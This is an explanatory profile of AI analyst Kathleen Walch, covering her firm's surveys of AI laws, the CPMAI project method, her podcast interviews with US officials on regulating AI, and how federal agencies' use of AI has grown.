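# Kathleen Walch on AI Laws, Regulation and Government Use of AI

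## Who is Kathleen Walch, and what did her firm's surveys of AI laws cover?

Kathleen Walch is an AI analyst, trainer and podcast host. She and Ronald Schmelzer founded Cognilytica, an AI research, advisory and training firm. Since 2024 she has worked for the Project Management Institute (PMI), the association for project managers that bought Cognilytica. Most of her work concerns how organisations should run AI projects, and it led her to law and policy. Cognilytica surveyed AI laws in countries around the world, and Walch discussed regulation and interviewed US officials on the firm's podcast, AI Today.

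### Career and roles

Walch's background is in marketing. According to *Kathleen Walch*, her biography on TechTarget, a technology news site she writes for, she took a marketing degree at Loyola University, managed large direct-mail campaigns at Harte Hanks, and then founded HourlyBee, an online scheduling service for home services. In the PMI interview *Preparing Project Managers for an AI-Driven Future* (2024), she said that she and Schmelzer were working on TechBreakfast, a series of events where startups showed off their products, when AI began to appear in all the demonstrations around 2016, mostly as voice assistants. Companies wanted AI but struggled to apply it to their own problems. The two founded Cognilytica the next year.

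The firm gave much of its public commentary on the AI Today podcast. Walch said in QRP International's *PMI and AI* (2026), an interview on a training company's site, that the podcast was in its ninth season by February 2026. She and Schmelzer co-hosted the episodes on AI laws, but PMI's *AI Today™ Podcast* page now lists Walch as the only host.

Her closest tie to the US government outside the podcast is through ATARC, the Advanced Technology Academic Research Center (ATARC's *AI and Data Policy Working Group Charter*, 2024). It runs conferences and working groups where federal technology officials meet vendors and academics, and ATARC's *CIO & Executive Leadership Summit* page lists Amazon Web Services, Zoom and GitLab among its partners. Walch helped launch its AI working group, and TechTarget describes her as its chair, but ATARC's own pages describe a shared role. An older page listed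 Walch and Schmelzer as "analyst co-chairs" with four co-chairs from government, two of them from the Department of Veterans Affairs. ATARC's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics Mission Area* page lists her as "analyst chair" with a government chair from the Department of Transportation, though it may be out of date because it still gives her employer as Cognilytica. The group's stated aims include recommending AI that saves agencies money and identifying the contracts through which they can buy it, so its focus is more on adoption than regulation.

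Walch has also advised the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that issues widely used principles on AI. According to her TechTarget biography, in 2019 she joined both ONE AI, the OECD's network of AI experts, and an expert group on AI risk and accountability. The OECD's own records are broadly consistent with her joining ONE AI that year. The OECD (2020) reported that a committee decided to create the network in July 2019 and that it first met in Paris on 26 and 27 February 2020, where Walch presented Cognilytica's "7 patterns of AI", a scheme for classifying uses of AI.

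The second half fits less well. A consultation paper by the OECD (2021) lists Walch, among the business members, in a different group of more than sixty experts who worked on classifying AI systems. They built a framework that describes a system by its context, data, model and task, so that policymakers can tell what kind of system it is. Slides from the OECD (2022) show that in March 2022 there were still expert groups on "classification & risk" and on "tools & accountability", but list none on risk and accountability together. A group with that name now exists, and the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page describes its work on guidance for companies. Walch may well have joined it later, but 2019 looks too early.

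### CPMAI and the business of AI training

At its annual summit in Los Angeles on 19 September 2024, PMI announced that it had acquired Cognilytica. According to PMI's *Project Management Institute Leading the Transformation of the Project Management Profession* (2024), both founders joined the institute and brought the podcast and the firm's research and courses with them. Walch is now PMI's Director of AI Engagement and Community.

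The most valuable thing PMI bought was probably CPMAI, short for Cognitive Project Management for AI, the method for running AI projects that Walch co-developed. The announcement called it Cognilytica's flagship. The idea behind it is that an AI project is mainly a data project, so a team that manages it like ordinary software will spend its effort in the wrong place. Walch and Schmelzer (2025), in *6 Phases to Run a Successful AI Project*, set out the steps:

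1. **Business understanding.** The team defines the problem and asks whether AI is the right way to solve it at all.
2. **Data understanding.** It finds out what data exists, whether it can get at the data, and whether the data reflects the real situation.
3. **Data preparation.** It cleans, labels and standardises the data and removes duplicates.
4. **Model development.** It chooses a model and trains it towards the goals from the first phase.
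5. **Model evaluation.** It checks the model against both technical and business criteria, including fairness.
6. **Model operationalization.** It puts the model to work and sets up monitoring, because data and conditions change.

Teams can go back to an earlier phase, since bad data in phase two may mean rethinking the problem in phase one. The order matters mostly because it rules out choosing a model first and looking for a use afterwards.

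PMI sells this method as a course and a certificate. On 30 September 2025 it replaced the CPMAI certificate with one under its own name, PMI-CPMAI, and government is one of the markets for it. In June 2026, PMI (2026) announced that US agencies could get the training more quickly through Tradewinds, an online marketplace that the Department of War runs for buying AI products and services. PMI argued for the training partly by citing figures from the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, which show that federal uses of AI rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Contractors are also customers, and #GovCom Unfiltered's *AI, Project Management & GovCon*, a podcast episode for companies that sell to the government, promoted Walch's method as one "now recognized in government proposals".

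Walch has a direct commercial interest in AI adoption, because an agency that decides against AI doesn't need a course on managing AI projects. Her remark in the 2024 PMI interview that people who do not use AI in a few years will be "left behind" is also a reason to sign up for what her employer sells. This is a reason to look for outside evidence when she describes adoption as urgent, though it doesn't make her advice wrong. The first phase of CPMAI allows for the answer that AI is the wrong tool.

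It is less obvious whether this business interest favors or opposes regulation. Rules that stopped agencies from using AI would hurt the business, but rules that made them document, test and oversee it might help, since people would have to learn how. In the 2026 announcement, a PMI manager listed "increased expectations around oversight" among the pressures on agencies that the training would help them meet. Walch described governance and ethics there as added layers of complexity, and cited PMI research in which 31% of complex projects failed to achieve their intended benefits. That figure covers complex projects generally, so it is little evidence about AI projects in particular.

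### The surveys of AI laws, 2020 to 2022

Walch and Schmelzer devoted at least three episodes of AI Today to AI laws. The published descriptions, a few sentences each, show what the hosts discussed but are poor evidence of their conclusions.

The first, Cognilytica's *AI Around the World*, came out on 5 March 2020 and lasted 24 minutes. The two discussed the firm's research on how countries were approaching AI and on their "legal and regulatory postures". Cognilytica introduced the subject by saying that countries compete for advantage in AI much as companies do.

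TechTarget's *The state of AI defined by global adoption and regulation* describes findings from three Cognilytica reports. It covers the same combination of national strategies and national laws, so it probably describes the same research or a close successor. The article attributes the findings to the firm and doesn't link them to Walch personally. It says Cognilytica evaluated every country's legal position on subjects including data privacy, AI ethics and bias, and lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. The main finding was that most countries had no significant laws in many of these areas. The European Union had been the most active in proposing rules. In the United States, federal and state lawmakers were looking mainly at self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and data privacy.

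The article's most useful idea is the distinction between permissive and restrictive laws. Many countries were loosening their vehicle laws to allow self-driving cars on the roads, while 13 countries were considering laws to prevent the use or development of autonomous weapons. Because both kinds count as AI laws, the number of such laws would be a bad measure of how tightly a country controls AI. The article also warned that stricter privacy rules might have unintended consequences for AI, and predicted that within ten years there would be laws for situations nobody had yet considered.

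A companion report ranked countries' AI strategies, taking into account government funding, research, venture capital and investment by large companies. France, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States tied for first. China came just behind because its largest companies were investing less. Cognilytica thought many of the countries with the strongest strategies were also becoming more forward-thinking about regulation. This suggests the firm saw law as part of a country's readiness for AI at least as much as a check on AI.

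The third report gives a reason to be cautious about survey answers in this field. Cognilytica asked more than 1,500 people about their organisations' plans. Just over 40% expected to implement AI by 2025, yet almost 90% expected to have some AI implementation in progress within two years. The article attributed this to people still misunderstanding what counts as AI. That seems plausible, though the two questions may have measured different things, since a project in progress is not a finished one. A survey of laws has the same problem, because someone has to decide which laws are about AI.

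Cognilytica returned to the subject on 3 June 2021 with a 42-minute episode, *Revisiting Worldwide Laws and Regulation around Data and AI*. The firm said it had analysed "over 200 countries", with an emphasis on various regions, states and territories. The United Nations has 193 member states, so the total must include some non-members, and perhaps territories that most people would not call countries. The stated scope had also widened from AI laws to include data laws, which affects any count because many countries have a privacy law and far fewer have a law about AI. The firm promised key findings in the episode's description but did not give any there.

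The third episode, on 5 October 2022, was part of a series on ethical and responsible AI. In Cognilytica's *Impact of Emerging Laws and Regulations on AI* (2022), the hosts discussed the global and regional effects of laws on data and AI. The firm mentioned no new survey. Its one substantive remark, that laws may be slow to catch up with a fast-changing technology, was the premise of the discussion rather than a finding.

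Cognilytica's method remains the weak point, because neither the episode descriptions nor the TechTarget article explains who read the laws, in which languages, up to what date, or what made a law "significant". The firm's claims to have covered "every country" and "over 200 countries" also don't show how closely it looked at each one.

### Countries examined and countries with AI laws

The Law Library of Congress, the legal research service of the US Congress, also surveyed AI regulation around the world, on a page last updated in March 2021, shortly before Cognilytica's second episode. Its survey covered much of the same ground, including data protection, self-driving vehicles and autonomous weapons. The library described regulation as "still in its infancy", with the rules for testing self-driving vehicles the most advanced. This is good support for Cognilytica's main finding, because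 the library has specialists in foreign law and, unlike Cognilytica, does not sell AI courses.

The Law Library followed this in 2023 with a list of jurisdictions that had enacted or proposed legislation referring to AI. Cantekin explained in *Introducing the Law Library's New Multi-jurisdiction Report on Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the report cites each law and links to the text where possible, so readers can check the entries. The test for inclusion is clear but very broad. Any legislation that refers to AI qualifies, whether it is a general framework for all AI systems or a narrow rule on self-driving cars or hiring software.

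By 2026 there were more AI laws to count. *AI legislation*, a study by the technology review site Comparitech, examined 178 countries and found that 33 were under comprehensive AI legislation and another 47 were working towards national laws. If the two groups do not overlap, 98 countries had neither.

The "over 200 countries" in the 2021 episode is the number of countries examined, not the number with AI laws. Comparing it with Comparitech's 33, which counts countries with AI laws, therefore can't show a rise or a fall. The comparable figure is 178, which also counts countries examined. The difference between 178 and 200 probably has more to do with territories and small states than with law.

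The second number also depends heavily on definitions. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a paper that classifies approaches to AI regulation, contrasts the British approach, which has no legally binding requirements, with the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law, which has financial penalties. Both are called AI regulation, but a survey that counts guidance will include Britain, while one that counts only binding law may not. The United States would similarly meet the Law Library's test but not Comparitech's. Comparitech records no federal AI legislation there, yet the country has a federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and a number of state laws on AI.

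Comparitech's categories are not always clearly defined. It appears to count China among the 33, though it describes Chinese AI laws as focused on generative AI and synthetic content, which falls short of comprehensive. It also gave Denmark a point for a copyright reform that had not yet passed.

Of the 33 countries that Comparitech lists as having a comprehensive AI law, 27 are included because they belong to the European Union and are bound by the same act. The 33 make up a little under a fifth of the world's countries, but their laws come from only seven sources, the EU and the six other countries.

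## What has Walch said about regulating AI without holding back innovation?

Walch's firm counted AI laws around the world, but she has said little about how strict such laws should be. She has mostly talked about using AI responsibly, saying that agencies should be able to defend their decisions and that people should stay accountable for what they do with AI. Those views are compatible with either strict laws or hardly any.

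### Congress and the "stifle innovation" remark

Walch's fullest remarks on the government's role come from Exploring AI in Government, a 2019 podcast series paid for by the contractor Accenture Federal Services. Dominic Delmolino, the company's chief technology officer, was the host, and Walch was the "guest analyst". Their first interview was with Will Hurd, then a Republican congressman from Texas, who has a computer science degree and spent almost ten years in the CIA.

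Hurd said that the United States needed "a regulatory environment that doesn't stifle innovation", according to the transcript in Accenture Federal Services' *Exploring AI in Government Ep 2* (2019). Technical.ly, a technology news site, quoted the line when the series launched and correctly credited him. Walch had asked what it would take to "master AI", not about regulation. Delmolino asked the next question, so Walch neither repeated Hurd's line nor responded to it.

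Walch herself said in the introduction that "there are many policy issues Congress will need to address". She later asked Hurd what role "Congress or regulatory agencies" should play in making sure people use AI responsibly. He wanted more hearings with experts, and diplomacy with allies over military uses. He also wondered whether an algorithm should influence who leaves prison early and whether anyone could audit such a decision afterwards, but said, "I don't know what the answers are."

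Hurd was more definite about data breaches. He counted 47 sets of laws on how companies must notify people after their information is stolen, and thought one national law could be the starting point for a wider debate on privacy. Walch called his answer "great use cases and examples" and went on to her question about Congress. Her comment was ordinary politeness from an interviewer and doesn't show that she supports a federal privacy law.

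The other guest, Mona Siddiqui, chief data officer at the Department of Health and Human Services, told Delmolino that AI had "enormous policy implications", including for ethics and the legal use of data. She said she hoped experts from across the department would develop a policy together. Walch asked her about data and projects rather than rules. Walch mentioned "what we need to do to stay competitive" globally at the end of the episode, which was about as close as she came to discussing Hurd's worry about innovation.

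### Accountability, bias and limits on government use

In Accenture Federal Services' *Exploring AI in Government Ep 4* (2019), an episode on responsible AI, Walch said that federal agencies serve all citizens and "need to demonstrate their decisions are without reproach". She added that they have a "huge opportunity to help define the rules" for AI in all industries.

The first statement sets a very high standard, but she didn't say who should judge the agencies or what should happen when they fall short. The second suggests that she is comfortable with government shaping how businesses use AI, but agencies can do that through what they buy and the example they set as well as through regulation. Both lines come from an introduction that seems scripted, so the wording may be partly the sponsor's.

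Her guest Michael Karlin had helped develop Canada's directive on automated decision-making, an administrative policy that binds government departments. About 255 people from universities, civil society and industry first helped write a white paper. Officials then drafted the directive in an online document where anyone could watch and comment.

The directive scales its rules to the harm a system could do. A department completes an "algorithmic impact assessment", and the score determines what it must do. Karlin contrasted booking a campsite with issuing a quarantine order. Where a system has little effect on people's rights, there is "very little red tape". Where the effects could be serious, the department faces extra checks and ministers have to know what is going on. The officials limited the scope mostly to decisions about social services and left out national security. Karlin thought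 it better to try some rules and amend them than to wait until the government had all the answers.

This is the most useful idea in the series for regulating AI without holding back innovation, because it puts most of the burden on the few systems that could do real damage. Walch said Canada had "emerged as a leader" in recognising the need for responsible government AI, and asked how Karlin had got everyone to agree. She didn't say the United States should copy the directive, but Delmolino called Canada's approach "a solid example".

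Walch did agree with Karlin about "black boxes", systems whose reasoning people can't follow. He argued that most government services depend on a handful of factors, so a department could often replace a complex model with a decision tree, a sequence of simple tests that a person can trace. "So you're right," Walch replied, adding that this could provide an audit trail. This approach provides some accountability without a new law, and it fits her usual advice to check whether AI is the right tool.

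Walch mostly asked questions about bias. She asked Eric Daimler, who had worked on AI policy in the Obama White House, "how real of a risk" it was and whether agencies were thinking enough about ethics. Daimler said that algorithms do learn and express bias. He proposed having people check the system at the beginning, middle and end, since even a 1% failure rate is bad for the people in that 1%. Karlin thought that good data management would remove some bias but not all of it. In her closing remarks, Walch said that reducing bias was important and that the discussion of government's role should continue.

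Walch didn't name any use of AI that governments should give up. When she asked how the Canadian military was handling autonomous systems in warfare, Karlin talked about unarmed vehicles that could evacuate wounded soldiers. Walch then changed the subject without proposing a limit on weapons.

### Explainability and general AI

Walch came closest to calling for rules in advance of the technology when she interviewed Tim Persons, then chief scientist at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), in the final episode of the first season of Accenture Federal Services' *Exploring AI in Government*. Persons described three waves of AI, a scheme he took from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The first wave was systems that follow rules written in advance, such as tax software. The second was machine learning, which finds statistical patterns in data, and he thought the field was then at this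 stage. The third would be systems that understand context as people do, which he thought might never arrive.

Persons argued that people wouldn't trust AI with more advanced functions without explainability, the ability to find out why a system produced a given result. Investigators need to know why a self-driving car did one thing rather than another. If an algorithm makes a recommendation to a judge, the defendant's constitutional rights depend on knowing the reasons and data behind the recommendation.

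In 2019, Walch asked Persons how far away general AI was, meaning a system that could think and act like a human across all kinds of tasks. Persons stressed that he was giving a personal opinion and said "at least a half a century". Since then, AI has gone from mostly narrow tools to chatbots and agents that can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, and his forecast now looks cautious, even though he was a well-informed official.

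Walch gave no date for general AI, saying that experts disagreed about when it would come, "if ever". If it was the goal, she said, "we need to make sure" that "the right framework and governance" were in place. She did not say what the framework should contain or whether legislators should write it. Instead she asked whether explainable AI was achievable soon. Persons thought that this was possible for simple tasks but would get harder as systems became more complex, and that the GAO would have to rethink how it conducts oversight.

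Gil Alterovitz, the first director of AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs, gave a reason in the same episode not to insist on explanations. A patient might prefer a surgeon with a 99% success rate who can't explain the method to one with a 90% rate who can. He expected that standard measures of quality might eventually replace much of the need for explanations, as they have for laboratory tests. This argument seems right for surgery but much weaker for criminal sentencing, where a person needs the reasons to contest the decision. The transcript mislabels one of Alterovitz's answers, about deep learning and cloud computing, as "Kathleen", so it is easy to credit it to Walch.

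### Walch's later writing on governance

The clearest approval of outside regulation under Walch's name is in *A Framework for Trustworthy AI*, an article she wrote with her co-founder (Schmelzer and Walch, 2025). It advised organisations to encourage "thoughtful, regulated use" and "third-party certification or regulatory review where appropriate". The phrase "where appropriate" leaves open when a regulator should step in. They drew the framework from more than 60 existing ones, so it partly summarises what other people recommend.

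Walch told Hurd in 2019 that AI was a "job category killer" rather than a job killer, and that society needed to embrace the change. This is somewhat at odds with the framework, since according to the 2025 article, organisations should not build AI systems that cause major disruption to workers. She may have changed her mind, or the point may have come from Schmelzer or from one of the 60 frameworks.

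In *The New AI Standard*, Walch (2026) argued that AI can inform decisions but that people must remain accountable for the consequences. She wrote that organisations should decide beforehand where human judgement is mandatory, who answers for each decision, and what happens when an output is uncertain. She added that project managers can help them find where they need governance "without creating unnecessary friction".

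That phrase is the closest Walch comes in her own words to Hurd's line about innovation, but she was writing about the rules an organisation makes for itself, not the laws it has to obey. Two similar claims come from others. Her employer, PMI (2026), described organisations as deploying AI "faster than regulation can govern it". The notes to PMI's *AI Project Management in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, an episode of AI Today, attribute to the guest, Sumathi Arcot of AstraZeneca, the view that Walch's CPMAI method enables innovation under strict compliance rules.

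Karlin raised the weak point in relying on human oversight with Walch in 2019. If a system makes most of the decisions and usually gets them right, the people checking it get less practice and get worse at it. An organisation could follow Walch's advice, name an accountable person for every decision, and still miss the errors. In her 2026 article, Walch recommends feedback loops to improve the work over time, which might help, but she doesn't address this problem directly.

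### The EU AI Act and US laws

The European Union's AI Act scales its duties to risk, much as Canada's directive does, but it applies to companies as well as governments. It has four tiers:

- **Unacceptable risk:** The Act bans these practices outright. IBM's *What is the Artificial Intelligence Act of the European Union* gives the example of scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfavourable treatment.
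- **High risk:** These systems carry the heaviest duties. The law firm CMS advises companies to check their systems against the areas listed in an annex to the Act.
- **Limited risk:** Companies must be open about what the system is. A chatbot, for instance, has to tell users that they are dealing with AI.
- **Minimal risk:** Spam filters and most AI in video games need no intervention.

In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review. The amendment took effect on 27 July. Software Improvement Group (2026), a company that assesses software, stressed that it did not delay the whole Act. The original bans and the transparency duties kept their schedule.

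Walch's one direct remark on the EU AI Act is about its definition of AI. In a mid-2025 interview, What's the BUZZ?'s *How to Succeed in Your First AI Project*, she said the OECD had adopted Cognilytica's seven patterns as its definition of AI, and that this definition was "now in the EU AI Act". The patterns are types of AI use: hyper-personalisation, recognition, conversation, finding patterns and anomalies, prediction, autonomy, and goal-driven systems.

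Thales' *The EU AI Act* quotes the Act's definition of AI, which starts from a "machine-based system" that works with varying levels of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. The definition does not list seven uses. Walch may have been thinking of the OECD's separate framework for classifying AI systems, which she helped to develop and which describes a system partly by its task. Her remark is about her firm's influence, not whether the Act is a good law.

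Her podcast, AI Today, covered the Act in *The EU AI Act* (2023), a few months before the European Parliament passed it. The unsigned episode description called the Act "groundbreaking" and the world's first comprehensive AI law, but this is promotional text and doesn't show what Walch thought. The notice for another podcast, *Interview #52 Kathleen Walch*, mentions that she discussed global AI regulations but includes none of her comments.

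The United States has no comparable federal statute. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2020) counted a record number of AI bills in Congress in 2019, the year Walch interviewed Hurd, while the Trump administration moved towards a "light-touch" policy. By July 2020, Gibson Dunn found that many federal bills had stalled while a patchwork of state laws grew, and it has kept growing since. Lawyers at Paul, Weiss described the gap between state laws and federal policy as wider under Trump than under Biden, and discussed whether the federal government might override the states.

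In her PMI articles and the interviews above, Walch doesn't say whether Congress should pass a broad AI law, or whether such a law should replace the state ones. Her TechTarget biography lists her as a regular contributor to both TechTarget and Forbes, so she may have been more specific in her columns there.

### Firmer or lighter rules

The best argument for firm rules is that voluntary governance only works on organisations that want it. When an algorithm refuses someone a benefit, they usually can't go to another government, and they need a right to challenge the result whether or not the agency is conscientious. Supporters add that safeguards also help the industry. Bloomberg Law's *We Need to Stop Pretending That AI Regulation Stifles Innovation* argues that companies that fail to protect users will eventually run out of the data they need. Lord Holmes, the sponsor of an AI bill in the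 UK Parliament, told Hogg (2025) that the supposed choice between regulation and innovation was "complete nonsense".

That goes too far, because documentation and testing cost money, and some harmless projects will not be worth the expense. The EU has partly conceded this. According to Paul, Weiss, the European Commission wanted to simplify its rules and make Europe more competitive when it proposed the package that delayed the high-risk duties.

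Another argument for lighter rules is that future problems are hard to foresee. Daimler put it well in his interview with Walch and Delmolino. He said hardly anyone in 1995 or 2005 could have foreseen the problems of 2019, so firm standards from those years would have served the country badly. He was talking about ethical standards, but the argument applies at least as well to statutes, which are harder to change. The common argument that successful countries have lighter rules is less convincing. In Fortune (2024), the lawyer Sheena Jacob warned that "overregulation will stifle AI innovation" and pointed to Singapore, which has a national AI strategy but no laws that directly regulate AI. Singapore's success could owe more to the strategy than to the lack of such laws.

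Some of the dispute is about consistency. Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026) contrasted Europe's uniform rules with America's state-by-state approach. In it, Magnus Brunner, a European commissioner, defended the Act's "guardrails" as a source of trust. But a uniform law can be strict or lenient, so Hurd's complaint about 47 sets of breach laws was a reason to have one national law but didn't settle how strict that law should be.

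Walch's statements on accountability, audit trails and human review support part of the case for firm rules, while her dislike of "unnecessary friction" fits the case for lighter ones. She doesn't say whether a company that ignores this advice should be fined, or who should impose the fine. Her praise for Canada's directive doesn't show her view on regulating business, because the directive binds government departments.

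## What do Walch's interviews with officials show about government use of AI?

Shortly before the podcast series Exploring AI in Government began in July 2019, its host asked Walch what had surprised her most about federal adoption of AI. She named the number of different uses and the "broad range of agencies" that had adopted AI or were looking into it, according to the transcript of Accenture's *Sneak Preview* (2019). Nobody could check this against an official count at the time. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) explains that the first Trump administration did not order agencies to list their AI uses until 2020.

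### The two sets of interviews

Accenture Federal Services sponsored the series and sells AI services to the kind of agencies whose officials appeared on it. The workforce episode opens with an advertisement, read by Delmolino, about how the company helps agencies "reimagine how they achieve their mission". Studio 2G, part of Government Executive Media Group, produced the series. The page for Accenture's *Episode 9* on Nextgov, a government technology news site, carries a notice that Nextgov's editorial staff had no part in it.

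Walch said in the preview that the series would share lessons from "successful implementations". That probably affected who was invited, since neither the sponsor nor an official whose project had failed would have had much reason to arrange an interview.

The other interviews come from AI Today. Accenture didn't oversee Walch and Schmelzer's work there, though their own training business also gave them a stake in AI adoption.

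### A tool for finding reviewers

Dorothy Aronson, then chief information officer of the National Science Foundation (NSF), gave the most concrete example in the sponsored series. The NSF funds research and often asks outside experts to review proposals. Aronson said in Accenture's *Episode 8* that experts were especially hard to find for proposals that cross disciplines, since a reviewer might need to know both technology and psychology.

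Staff in several units had been working on this separately. Aronson brought them together with the central IT office, and they built a tool that suggests reviewers. They expected it to take two years, but the whole agency had it within six months. Using the tool is optional, so a bad suggestion does little harm.

Route Fifty's *Risk reduction for grants management* (2019) supports the timing. The tool matches keywords against a large store of past proposals and outside publications, then groups the results by meaning. About 40% of NSF staff were using it by October 2019, and Aronson called it a "low-risk project". But the article was a write-up for an innovation award and gives no evidence on whether the reviewers were better.

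The tool's later history is less clear. In 2024, Aronson, by then the NSF's chief AI officer, still cited it as an earlier success in FedScoop's *NSF is piloting an AI chatbot to connect people with grants*. But it isn't among the 17 uses on the NSF's *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Strategy* page, updated in December 2025. The agency may have retired it, or may no longer count it as AI. The page does list two proposals, neither yet in operation, to use a commercial product to match reviewers with their expertise or update their records. So at least one part of the NSF was still looking for help with much the same problem.

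### Staff trust in machine decisions

Walch told Aronson that government workers would "increasingly be required to implement decisions made by machines", and asked how agencies could ensure that staff trusted those decisions. Aronson didn't quite accept the premise, because the NSF wasn't introducing tools that took people out of decision-making. She thought trust would come from experience, as it has with navigation apps.

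She preferred to have people try a hundred examples and see whether the results made sense, rather than have her team ask vendors how their algorithms worked. She thought the testers should be people who knew the problem rather than IT staff.

This is sensible for suggesting reviewers but not enough for deciding who gets a benefit, because a tool that fails in 1% of cases has about a 37% chance of passing all of a hundred random tests. Walch didn't press Aronson on this.

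### Jobs and retraining

Walch was more definite about jobs, saying it was inevitable that "some jobs of today will go away" and that the government needed to plan for it. She asked how the government could equip its workers to move from low-value to high-value work, a goal of the president's management agenda.

Aronson shared the concern. She had promised herself not to consider a project finished until she had found a place for the people whose jobs it affected. One attempt to help such workers was Career Compass, a public competition for ways to show them which jobs might exist in five years and help them prepare. When she described it to a group of federal employees, some became nervous. She felt bad about that but thought it was better to warn them five years ahead than to let the change "drop" on them.

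The other guests in the episode, Justin Koufopoulos and Jeff Starr, were less worried. Both were Presidential Innovation Fellows, technologists who join the government for a fixed term. They had set out to identify the federal jobs AI was most likely to displace, but didn't find enough evidence of major displacement and ended up writing a playbook for agencies considering machine learning. Starr expected AI to change jobs rather than eliminate them.

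Their finding contradicts Walch less than it may seem to. Starr also said that federal adoption was not "proceeding rapidly", and the experience of agencies that barely use AI is weak evidence of what heavy use would do to jobs. The nervous employees also had some reason for concern. According to Brookings, the second Trump administration explicitly linked AI to workforce cuts in 2025 through its Department of Government Efficiency, though that doesn't show that AI took over the work of the people who left.

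Aronson was also testing retraining through Udacity, an online course provider. Volunteers from 10 agencies were learning data analysis or data science, according to NIST's *Agencies are launching new reskilling, IT career opportunities*. The training had started only a week before the interview, so Aronson had no results yet. She had learned from the applications that many interested employees lacked the basic skills to qualify, and she planned to work out what more elementary training they needed. Aronson also helped lead workforce efforts at the federal CIO Council, whose *Data Science Training* later announced a pilot for 60 employees. That pilot may not have grown out of the Udacity trial.

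### Data and where to begin

Tim Persons of the GAO gave the most practical advice on adoption in Accenture's *Episode 9*. Walch asked what agencies that were just getting started should learn from the others. He had three answers:

- **Start with the problem.** An agency should ask what problem it wants to solve or what risk it wants to reduce. If it starts with the technology, everything looks like a nail. He suggested going through a job task by task and asking employees what they would fix if they had a magic wand.
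- **Get the data right.** Agencies have a lot of data, but often in formats that make it hard to share or analyse. He wanted chief data officers to have equal standing with chief information officers, who control and secure the systems.
- **Test offline.** Agencies need a separate space to try a system and reduce the risks before they rely on it.

Walch called these "great things for agencies to start thinking about". The first two match the opening phases of CPMAI. The agreement has some value as evidence because Persons worked for a watchdog that did not sell courses.

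In his research for the playbook, Starr similarly found that some agencies had kept their data in good order for reasons unrelated to machine learning, and were well ahead when they started using it. He also found that some of the quicker agencies let staff spend 10% or 20% of their time exploring AI with their boss's approval.

Walch gave her clearest opinion on data when she agreed with Persons that more agencies should think like the Census Bureau and publish what they have. She said that if agencies opened their datasets, they could learn from the public, and the public could use the data in its own AI projects. She didn't discuss privacy at that point, though it is the obvious difficulty with publishing much of what the government holds.

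Gil Alterovitz described how the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), where he worked, avoided part of that difficulty. It was running an "AI Tech Sprint", in which companies and universities worked on a set problem, such as matching patients to clinical trials. The department gave them large sets of synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones), or small sets under a simple agreement, so they could build and test tools without negotiating a full contract.

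An interviewer asked whether the VA's data was ready. The interviewer may not have been Walch, since the speaker labels in this part of the transcript are unreliable. Alterovitz answered that some of the data was more ready than the rest. The VA chose datasets that mattered to its mission, were large and of good enough quality, and interested outside developers, then improved them as people used them.

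He also described a research programme with more than 750,000 veteran volunteers, a study of acute kidney injury covering over 700,000 people, and a project that used AI to identify veterans at risk of suicide in the next month so that staff could call them. His figures were for how many people the data covered. He didn't say how many of the veterans who got a call were really at risk, or whether the calls helped.

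### The AI Today interviews

Walch and Schmelzer continued these conversations on AI Today. Cognilytica's published descriptions give the topics but very little of what the officials said:

- **Tim Persons, GAO.** The interview came out on 3 March 2021 and lasted 38 minutes. In AI Today's *Interview with Dr. Tim Persons* (2021), Cognilytica introduced it with the claim that AI was making federal employees more productive, and then listed privacy, accuracy, safety and the oversight of algorithms as concerns.
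- **Joy Bonaguro, State of California.** Her 38-minute interview followed on 24 March 2021. She had been the state's chief data officer since early 2020, with a mandate to improve how the state government used data, according to StateScoop's *California’s chief data officer of three years steps down*.
- **Justin Marsico, Bureau of the Fiscal Service.** Marsico was chief data officer at this part of the Treasury and oversaw the data it gives the public, including on USAspending.gov. AI Today's *Challenges in Federal AI Adoption, Interview with Justin Marsico* covered data governance, security and ownership, and where he saw the government using AI effectively.
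- **Neil Chaudhry, General Services Administration (GSA).** He discussed the federal AI Center of Excellence. His interview and Marsico's probably date from around 2021, since the hosts later discussed them alongside Bonaguro's as recent episodes.

In AI Today's *AI at the GSA, interview with Emily Murphy*, the hosts also interviewed the head of the GSA about how AI was helping the agency.

The only direct comparison between federal and state government comes from Cognilytica, which wrote in AI Today's *Data and AI at the State level, interview with Joy Bonaguro* (2021) that many states faced "many of the same data challenges, hiring needs". This is believable for the federal government, since Marsico's topics were mostly about data and Koufopoulos told Walch that the federal government was "woefully short of data scientists". But Bonaguro may not have put it the same way, and one official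 from the largest state can't speak for the other 49. A small state might have different problems, such as having nobody to do the job at all.

### The 2026 inventories

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, excluding those at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The count supports Walch's first impression of the number of uses, but the range of agencies is less impressive than it sounds. Brookings found that five large agencies have accounted for more than half of the total in each of the past three years, while the 11 small agencies that took part in 2025 had only 60 uses between them.

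The speed of growth is hard to determine. Government Executive reported a rise of 105%, from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings reported a rise of 69%, which implies about 2,130 uses in 2024. The GAO's count for that year, which PMI used to promote its training, was much lower than either. Some of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it had started to include research uses, its spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). On Brookings' figures, NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the increase.

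Many of these uses were still experiments or plans. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Much of the list therefore still fits Starr's 2019 description of agencies trying out AI.

The bigger change since 2019 is in the kind of AI agencies use. Aronson's team built a tool for one task, but by 2025 more than three quarters of the major agencies had given a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot to at least 10,000 employees, an official at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) said, according to FedScoop. A count of uses doesn't reflect this change well, because a department-wide chatbot may be one entry, just like a tool for one small office.

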